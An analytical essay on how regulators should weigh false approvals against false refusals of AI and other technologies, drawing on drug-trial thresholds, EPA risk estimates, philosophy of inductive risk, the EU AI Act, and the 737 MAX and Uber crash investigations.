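If cars that were 10% safer had replaced every human driver overnight, they would have saved roughly 3,500 lives a year at the 2015 death rate, or about 106,000 over 30 years. The study's largest estimates, which reach several hundred thousand lives, must therefore come mostly from later, better cars. Its case for early release depends on the cars improving faster once they are on the road. That is plausible, since developers learn from real traffic, but it is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. A bad early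 crash could also turn the public against the cars and slow their development and adoption.

The study also assumes that the regulator knows how safe the cars are. Driving in the US kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. If regulators counted only deaths, a fleet that was 10% safer than that would have to drive roughly 25 billion miles to show it with 95% confidence, while a fleet that was 75% safer would need about half a billion. Regulators can learn faster by also counting injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common, but a smaller safety improvement is still harder to confirm than a larger one.

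The study gives a good reason not to demand near-perfection, but much less reason to take a developer's word that its car is slightly better than a human driver.

### Electricity prices after Fukushima

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's other reactors stopped too. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less energy when it cost more, and that deaths rose in very cold weather, when heating protects people most.

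The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares these deaths with those from the accident in a research brief of the same name, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. The evacuation killed about 1,232 people, and radiation is projected to eventually kill 130. If the study's estimates hold for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people than that within four years.

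To pass the accident's total of 1,362 deaths in four years, higher prices would have to kill about 340 people a year, or roughly three in every 10,000 deaths in Japan. That change is too small to see in the national figures, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. The researchers have since retitled the paper *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*. In the revised abstract, they kept the finding about prices and cold weather but removed the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

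The study doesn't show that closing the reactors was a mistake. To show that, someone would have to estimate the chance that another reactor would have failed and how many people the failure would have harmed. The government could also have kept the reactors off and helped people pay for heating. But higher prices are only one way the shutdown could have killed people, since burning fossil fuels also pollutes the air.

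The evacuation also supports the critics' case. It was a precaution, and on these figures it killed about nine times as many people as radiation is expected to kill, though radiation would have harmed more people if everyone had stayed.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

The third study matters most here because it weighs the harm of both errors and finds that neither side is right in general. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how much risk a regulator should accept of approving a drug that doesn't work. By convention, a trial has at most a 2.5% chance of passing such a drug.

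Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting an effective one leaves their disease untreated. Isakov and his colleagues used American data on death and disability to estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting a drug for each of 25 deadly diseases, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best design accepted a chance of between about 24% and 28% of approving an ineffective drug, roughly ten times the usual threshold. For prostate cancer, the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

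A simplified calculation shows why the answer varies so much. Assume that half of the drugs entering a final trial work, and that the trial is large enough for 90% of the working drugs to pass at the usual threshold. The best threshold then depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other.

| Harm of approving a useless drug, relative to rejecting a good one | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a good one |
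|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| 3 times as great | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Equal | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One-tenth as great | 18.1% | 1.0% |

Under these assumptions, the usual threshold is correct if approving a useless drug is about three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for a mild condition with several treatments, but it is hard to defend for a disease that will kill the patient within a year.

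If good and bad candidates are not equally common, the regulator has to multiply the harm of each error by the chance of facing that kind of candidate. In the tumour example, a false approval loses 20 times as much as a sound one gains. The regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the assumption is false, so the weights are 0.02 × 100 = 2 for approving a bad program and 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 for refusing a good one. A trial of this program should therefore take more care to avoid rejecting a good program than to catch a bad one. If that chance were 10%, the weights would be 10 and 4.5, and catching a bad program would matter more.

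The drug study assumes that effective and ineffective candidates are equally likely, but a regulator that lowered its standards might attract weaker ones. The study also concerns harms that a trial can measure and that fall on one patient at a time, so it offers little help with an AI failure that could kill thousands at once. Still, it undermines the case for a single standard of proof for all medical AI. A program that finds untreatable cancers slightly earlier and one that spots strokes in time to treat them should probably face different tests.

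### Why officials may fear one error more

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could find no case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a new drug. Committees had often investigated approvals. An official who wants to keep their job therefore has a reason to ask for one more study, even when the delay will probably cause more deaths than the study prevents.

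Critics can use this to answer anyone who thinks regulators will naturally balance the two errors. If officials already give too much weight to false approvals, telling them to question optimistic assumptions harder could make the imbalance worse.

But the same self-interest can make officials too lenient when a disaster is rare or slow. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that elected officials near the end of a term have little reason to care about later costs, unlike a retiring farmer, who would get less for the farm if he ruined the soil. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the official who approved it will most likely leave office before one happens. Fear of blame should therefore make officials too strict about harms that appear quickly and too lenient about those that probably won't appear while they are in office.

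Industry and politics also push towards approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, in exchange for target dates for its decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical software lets more products skip review, which suggests that fear of approving too much has not paralysed the agency. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, warns that large companies might capture AI regulation so that it slows everyone except them.

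Which pressure is stronger probably varies by agency, so we can't generally tell from a regulator's incentives whether it is too cautious.

### Policy based on risks that nobody can measure

Critics object that, with the most advanced models, regulators would give up known benefits to guard against a danger that nobody can estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), whose book *AI Snake Oil* Tokson criticises, consider three ways to justify a probability of human extinction. A forecaster could count similar past events, but there are none. A forecaster could also derive the number from a theory, as physicists do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ wildly.

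Their main example is a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", chosen for skill at predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as AI's benefits are good, the approval threshold from the earlier formula is just under 1%, so a regulator would refuse approval based on the median expert's estimate but grant it based on the median superforecaster's.

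A track record also can't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true odds of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who reported the true odds.

They add the political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In their view, governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

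One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable and complements other tools, such as scenario planning.

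A deeper difficulty is that defenders of refusal also start from a lack of reliable probabilities. Gardiner, arguing for maximin, concludes from this that a regulator may refuse, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it may not. Better forecasting methods wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about who should win when the evidence is missing.

Kapoor and Narayanan say more about which policies they oppose in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": acting on anticipated instead of demonstrated harm, burdening people who aren't directly responsible, and bypassing normal democratic procedure. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They also doubt that blocking dangerous models would work for long, because rivals can match the best systems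 within months. They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning defences spread across society that still work when someone misuses a model.

People who think AI is powerful can also hold this position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that the speed of adaptation will set the pace of change. They write that slowing down can gain valuable time but blocks progress when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as already safer than human drivers. They also say that anyone who notices that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs should also ask how to speed up the trials.

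Others have tried to estimate the harm from delaying AI development itself. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *Declare and Justify*) notes that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. He proposes that a one-year pause should reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least that much. This is a demanding test, because it counts every death in that year as a result of the delay. If advanced AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.07%. Kokotajlo accepts 0.7% for people who care mainly about those now alive, and thinks a well-timed pause would reduce the risk by much more than that. Barnett thinks a pause might meet the threshold but doubts the explanations he has heard of how it would make AI safer.

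### AI as an extra check

Critics also say that regulators ask too much of AI when they judge it separately from the people who use it. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a study that found language models unsafe for use in laboratories because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. A researcher who works with such a model still looks for hazards, so it is more useful to measure how many the two miss together.

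In Radpour's illustration, a person catches 80% of hazards and a model catches 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so together they catch 94%. If the person is tired on a night shift and catches 50%, adding the model raises the share of hazards caught to 85%. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

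The 94% figure holds only if the person's and the model's mistakes are unrelated. If the model misses everything the person misses, the pair still catches only 80%. Radpour calls related mistakes the most dangerous case and notes that they arise when people defer uncritically to the machine. A person who stops looking and accepts the model's answer catches 70%, down from 80% when working alone.

Even if people become less attentive, though, a person and a model together still detect more than the person did alone, as long as their mistakes stay unrelated and the person's own detection rate doesn't fall from 80% to below a third. This is a strong argument for allowing mediocre systems to advise people, provided that someone checks whether those people stay attentive, but it doesn't support letting the systems replace them. Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which may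 understate the problem in a busy laboratory where people learn to ignore a machine that interrupts them all day.

A regulator might therefore sensibly approve the tumour program as a second reader, used after the radiologist has recorded an opinion, but refuse it as a first reader that tells the radiologist where to look.

### When scrutiny causes delay

Defenders of the cost asymmetry argument can reply that nearly all these deaths come from restricting a technology. Kalra and Groves compared dates on which self-driving cars could go on sale, and the study of Japan examined the effects of shutting down reactors. Neither study found that anyone died because a regulator asked a developer to justify an assumption.

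The critics largely agree. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary tests before release among the less extraordinary measures on their scale, and think that such tests, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

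This defence of scrutiny fails when people have to wait for the answer. Japan's reactors could not restart until they passed a review under new safety standards, so for anyone struggling to pay a heating bill, the review had the same effect as a ban.

In the tumour example, at 2% doubt, the trial had an expected gain of 0.21 over immediate approval. Suppose the trial's cost of 0.5 covers only the direct expense, the trial takes a year, and hospitals would otherwise use the program for ten years, with its benefits and harms spread evenly over that time.

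| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Approve without a trial | 2.90 |
| Keep the program off the market during the trial | 2.75 |
| Let hospitals use it during the trial | 3.04 |

The trial is worth running if hospitals can use the program in the meantime, but not if they have to wait a year. The longest wait it could justify is about seven months.

More generally, a regulator should make people wait for the result only if it would refuse the system without one. If the doubt is below the approval threshold (4.8% in this example), each month of use does more good than harm on average, so waiting makes things worse. Waiting protects people when the doubt is above the threshold. The main exception is a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

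A company with a product on sale may lose interest in finishing the trial, as the makers of the drugs approved in 2008 often did. The regulator could prevent this by granting an approval that expires after a year unless the company delivers the results.

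## The case for questioning pessimistic assumptions equally

Even questions that cost nothing and delay nobody can mislead a regulator if they all move the risk estimate in the same direction. A pessimistic assumption is one that, if false, makes the estimate too high. For example, the estimate for the tumour program might assume that a tumour missed by both the program and the radiologist is never found in time, although some patients will come back for another scan.

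Suppose a risk estimate is the product of ten numbers. Five are too low by a factor of 1.2 and five are too high by the same factor, so the errors cancel and the estimate is right. A reviewer then tests only the five optimistic numbers, the ones that are too low, and corrects each one. Every correction is fair, but the estimate is now 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times the true value.

An error of that size could change the decision on the tumour program. If there is really a 4% chance that the assumption about radiologists is false, the regulator should run the trial, which is worth 2.22 units. If the regulator believes the chance is 10%, it will reject the program at once and lose that value. Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the regulator allows for whatever it hasn't checked. The bias comes from treating the untested pessimistic numbers as settled.

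People who hold this view want regulators to test the assumptions that could change a decision, whether optimistic or pessimistic. They don't necessarily want less scrutiny. If a regulator is about to refuse approval, exposing a false pessimistic assumption might change its decision, but exposing another false optimistic one would not.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks from chemicals. The agency looked for a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk would almost certainly not exceed, and tended to choose a cautious value at each step.

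- **Emissions.** The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It also assumed that companies would use new dyes for 40 years, more than three times their average economic life.
- **Exposure.** Its estimates of "maximum individual risk" assumed that someone spent a whole lifetime at the most polluted spot without ever going indoors.
- **Effect on the body.** It converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which makes the risk look about 13 times as high when the data come from mice. It also counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

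Many of these choices are defensible individually, but their effects multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. When analysts estimated the risk from one dry-cleaning fluid using two values for each of three factors, their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

A regulator may not realise how cautious its combined estimate is. Suppose it multiplies n factors, each set at its 95th percentile, the value that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose also that the factors are independent, equally uncertain and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of s, its 95th percentile is 1.645s above its median, so the sum of all n is 1.645ns above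 the median of the total. But the standard deviation of the total is only s√n, because high and low values partly cancel. The combined estimate is therefore 1.645√n standard deviations above the median, so it becomes more cautious as factors are added.

| Number of factors | Percentile of the combined estimate | Chance that the true risk is higher | Percentile for each factor that would give 95% overall |
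|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 95th |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 83rd |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 79th |

For example, the number of patients the tumour program harms each year might depend on four such factors, namely how many scans it reads, what share of them contain tumours, what share of those tumours both readers miss, and what share of the missed tumours do serious harm. Suppose the 95th percentile of each factor is twice its middle value. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 16 times the middle estimate, but the 95th percentile of the product is only four times the middle estimate. If the middle estimate is five patients a year, the regulator would prepare for 80 when it meant to prepare for 20.

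The effect is weaker if the factors tend to rise together, for instance because overworked hospitals both miss more tumours and follow up fewer patients. The effect also works in the other direction, so a company that sets all four factors at their 5th percentiles gets an estimate with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too high.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report each plausible estimate with its probability, and officials to use the weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound, but nearly twice the more likely figure. They accept that for some steps the probabilities would have to come from experts' judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust in estimates of extinction risk.

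Using the average of an uncertain factor instead of its 95th percentile doesn't always make a regulator less cautious. Rare high values pull up the average of a lognormal factor, and if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the average is higher than the 95th percentile. Some estimates of catastrophic risk from AI may be that uncertain.

An upper bound also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. Boeing could have used cautious numbers throughout its analysis of MCAS and still overlooked the risk of a single faulty sensor. Risk assessors disagree about whether their profession exaggerates risks. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed Congress's view that risk assessors exaggerate.

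### Comparing risks on different scales

Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious complaint is that officials exaggerate some risks more than others. If they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, they could still rank the risks correctly. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and scientists overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then appears 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If officials ban B and people switch to A, more of them get cancer.

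Something like this nearly happened when the EPA proposed to cut the lead in petrol. The agency thought the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease, but critics worried that it would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. To estimate the danger of benzene, analysts had taken results from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the ordinary concentration and applied them to the whole population. They counted deaths from lead only among white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The lead rule survived because the estimated benefits were still much larger, and because further analysis suggested the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions.

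An AI regulator could make the same mistake by comparing a cautious estimate for a new system with an ordinary average for current practice. In the earlier example, radiologists alone miss 12 tumours in 100, and radiologists with the program miss five even if the company's assumption is false. If one-sided corrections multiplied that five by 2.5, radiologists with the program would seem to miss 12.5, and the regulator would reject the program as worse than none.

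Nichols and Zeckhauser also reject the argument that people dislike risk and so want officials to use the high estimate. They imagine someone choosing between two chemicals. One carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer each year. The other is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. An upper bound makes the second look worse, yet its average risk is 1 in 20,000. Since the person either gets cancer or doesn't, even someone very averse to risk should choose the second.

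The choice is more complicated for a whole population, because the second chemical could harm many people at once, as could a fault in an AI system that thousands of hospitals use. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. If one such accident is worse, officials should give it more weight as an outcome by raising L in the earlier formula, without overstating its probability, p.

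### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

This remedy relies on scientists to estimate the risk and officials to decide how much it matters. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can separate the two jobs. The difficulty is inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists themselves have to weigh the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

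Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor might use the vaccine on children and a vet might use it on pet monkeys, and the doctor needs to be surer that it is safe. A single verdict can't suit both, since the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet, but both can use a probability.

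Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considers the problem one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admits that physics books state their laws without attaching probabilities.

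The philosopher Isaac Levi took a third position in *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, first published in 1960. He thought scientists could accept a hypothesis without weighing practical consequences, because accepting it isn't the same as acting on it. The standards of scientific inference, not the scientist's own preferences, would determine how much evidence is enough. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, uses Rudner's drug example to defend a similar view. A scientist might accept that the drug isn't toxic and still oppose its general use until there have been more tests.

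Levi's distinction is less useful to a regulator than to a laboratory scientist, because approval usually follows when a regulator's technical staff conclude that the tumour program is "safe enough". Their standard of evidence therefore has to reflect how serious a mistake would be, as Rudner says, unless they follow Jeffrey and report a probability instead.

They have good reason to follow Jeffrey, because otherwise the regulator may count the same harm twice. Suppose the staff multiply their estimate of p by 2.5 because the stakes are high, and the decision-makers then apply the 4.8% threshold, which already reflects a loss of 100 units. The regulator then refuses any system for which the staff's original estimate is above 1.9%. Nobody chose the loss that would justify this threshold, which is about 257 units per false approval.

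### Value judgements inside the numbers

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a reason to doubt that staff can give decision-makers a neutral probability. Researchers make choices under uncertainty long before they reach a conclusion, and decision-makers may never hear about those choices. For example, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. In a study of a toxic chemical, false alarms tend to lead to too much regulation and missed effects to too little.

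Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third review, in 1990, in which seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. That review led Maine to relax its rules.

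The counts could differ without anyone being dishonest, because some growths were borderline and a pathologist had to decide which mistake to risk. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could recognise them.

Douglas thinks values should affect how much evidence scientists demand, but not that scientists should report whatever result would be safest. She rejects letting what people want to see determine whether they see a tumour. She also finds it implausible to care about only one of the two errors. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner that scientific advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

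The same problem could arise in the radiologist trial. Suppose the program misses 20 tumours. Of these, the radiologists clearly catch 15 and clearly miss two. For the other three, they write "probably harmless, scan again in six months". If those three count as catches, the radiologists caught 90%, as the company claimed, and the combined miss rate is one tumour in 100. If they count as misses, the catch rate is 75% and the combined miss rate is 2.5 in 100.

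A sceptical reviewer would be tempted to count all three as misses, and the company would be tempted to count them all as catches. The staff could agree on a rule before seeing the results, or give the decision-makers both figures and explain the difference. Both methods still involve a value judgement, but the decision-makers can see it.

### Measuring accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define that level. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) shows that a company must decide which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test the system on, and what score is good enough. Each decision involves a judgement about which errors matter.

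The first example is a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is so rare that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". The invented figures below compare that useless program with two real detectors on 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Correct answers | Share of melanomas found |
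|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% |
| Detector 1 | 18 | 400 | 96.0% | 90% |
| Detector 2 | 19 | 1,400 | 86.0% | 95% |

The useless program has the highest share of correct answers because that measure counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Ranking the programs by the share of melanomas found puts Detector 2 first, but this leaves out false alarms, so a program that sent everyone to a dermatologist would get a perfect score.

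Detector 1 is better than the useless program if missing a melanoma is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm (400 divided by 18). Detector 2 is better than Detector 1 only if a missed melanoma is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator that looked only at missed cancers would therefore be making a strong value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people object to any such ratio because it weighs a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

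The Act requires companies to list their measures, justify them and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set procedures and leave the hardest judgements to companies. The researchers favour reporting each measure separately, because a combined score hides how much weight each one received.

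Separate figures also suit Jeffrey's approach. One hospital might use a detector to replace yearly dermatologist examinations, while another might use the same detector to help general practitioners decide whom to refer. The first hospital needs a better detector than the second does, and each can judge from the two error counts whether this one is good enough.

### Which costs count?

Whether two errors seem to have unequal costs depends partly on which costs people count. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) make this objection about chatbots in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. Companies and regulators warn people against treating a chatbot as human, because some users become dependent on it or trust it too much. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that these harms are real, but argue that institutions ignore the harm of discouraging conversations that help people, including some neurodivergent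 users who find it easier to think in long exchanges with a machine. They call the resulting asymmetry "an artefact of which costs the frame was designed to count".

Bye and Kuhlmann don't measure the neglected harms against the familiar ones, so they haven't shown that the two are equal. But their argument shows that anyone who relies on an asymmetry should first look for harms on both sides. In the tumour example, the benefit of 5 units might leave out patients in towns with no radiologist, whose scans would otherwise wait for weeks. If counting them raised the benefit to 50, the threshold for approval without a trial would rise from 4.8% to about 33%.

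### When one-sided scrutiny restores balance

Defenders of unequal scrutiny can reasonably reply that the evidence already leans towards approval when it reaches the regulator. The applicant usually chooses the tests, pays for them and writes the summary, and Casper and colleagues have described why companies keep unfavourable findings to themselves. A reviewer who concentrates on the favourable claims may be correcting a bias rather than introducing one.

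Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, support part of this reply. They treat the developers and users of decision-making software as agents of the public who may put their own interests first and can use trade secrecy to hide it. If a system makes far more errors of one kind than another, they would presume that the company should disclose more about it, but let the company rebut that presumption. For example, there could be a good explanation for a melanoma detector that gives many false alarms but misses few cancers.

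To see when the reply works, suppose radiologists catch 14 of every 20 tumours that the program misses. The company runs five trials with 20 such tumours in each and submits only the best result, which will be about 16 on average. A reviewer who subtracts two will then be about right on average. But if the company runs one trial and reports it, the result will average 14, and subtracting two will bias the reviewer's estimate down to 12.

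A reviewer can overcorrect a company's favourable figure. Replacing it with the best available estimate removes the bias, but if the reviewer uses the worst plausible figure instead, and does the same for every other factor, the caution compounds in the way Nichols and Zeckhauser describe.

Somebody also has to challenge the pessimistic assumptions. The applicant will often do it, since it wants approval. But a small company may lack the staff, and any company may hesitate to dispute an assumption in the regulator's guidance. An established firm may even welcome a pessimistic assumption that keeps competitors out.

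Finally, the decision-makers must not already lean towards refusal. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA does, partly from fear of blame. If they are right, a review that restored balance to the evidence could still lead to too many refusals.

A regulator can avoid some of this guesswork by requiring companies to register every trial in advance and report all the results. Five trials together cover 100 tumours, so their combined result is more reliable than the best single result after a deduction. A fixed deduction also gives companies a reason to run ten trials and report only the best.

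A regulator can discover that its estimates were too optimistic more easily than that they were too pessimistic. If it approves a dangerous system, the harm may eventually reveal the mistake, but if it refuses a safe one, there is no record of use to show that the refusal was wrong. The regulator could let some of the systems it refuses run in shadow deployment, where they affect nobody's care, and compare their errors with its predictions.

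## How often optimistic assumptions about AI have failed

Accident reports document the best-known failures of optimistic assumptions. A regulator can learn from them how an assumption failed and how much harm followed, which helps estimate L, the loss from a false approval. They are much less useful for estimating p, the chance that an assumption is false, because investigators study only the systems that failed. If ten of 1,000 systems that rely on human supervisors kill someone, investigators may find an inattentive supervisor in all ten cases, but they won't know how many of the other 990 systems had supervisors who were just as inattentive.

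To estimate p, researchers need to start with a whole group of systems, readers or journeys and count the failures. Even then, they can miss a false assumption that hasn't been tested. For example, if pilots would respond wrongly to a certain fault, the assumption that they'll respond correctly is false on every flight, but nobody finds out until the fault occurs.

### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

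MCAS, the system that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, was conventional automation and involved no AI. But the assumption that failed was about human supervision, as it could be in many approvals of AI. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four things that Boeing assumed would be true if MCAS activated by mistake:

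- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could override it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a flight simulator, where it moved the stabiliser (the adjustable part of the tail) as MCAS would and observed how they responded. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. On a real flight, that fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the air therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the one tested in the simulator.

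In October 2018 the fault occurred on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The fault occurred again on the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few of these movements, and all 189 people on board died.

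Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of what a faulty sensor could do and an instruction to follow the existing emergency procedure. Safety therefore still depended on the pilots' response. In March 2019 a sensor fault triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor but still had to pull hard on the controls to stay level, and that the motor seems to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. All 157 people on board died.

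Boeing could have questioned its assumptions by adding the other warnings to the simulator tests. The FAA could also have questioned them, since it accepted Boeing's safety assessment and its own guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would act immediately. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had reported that no methods existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

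The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed from Boeing's assumptions on all three flights, including the one that landed safely. Investigators examined these flights because two of them crashed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such assumptions fail.

Boeing also assumed that earlier results would carry over to a new setting. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, report that the company offered regulators the system's success in a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in key ways. The mistakes killed 346 people and grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

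### The operator of Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the self-driving system that controlled the car, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's safety strategy assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time.

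The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to respond in such emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit the woman.

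The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's mistake was to assume that the operator would be attentive.

Uber had evidence against this assumption. Each car had a camera facing the operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation. Uber also kept no record of how many videos they checked, so no one can calculate a violation rate from the 18 cases.

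A good record may have made the problem worse. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the system in control. Research the board cites shows that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail.

Uber had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. To avoid possible radar interference, it had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. With fewer protections left, a lapse in the operator's attention was more likely to kill someone, so L rose even if p stayed the same.

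No regulator had to approve the tests. Arizona had no safety-focused application process, and the federal road safety regulator only asked companies for voluntary self-assessments. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

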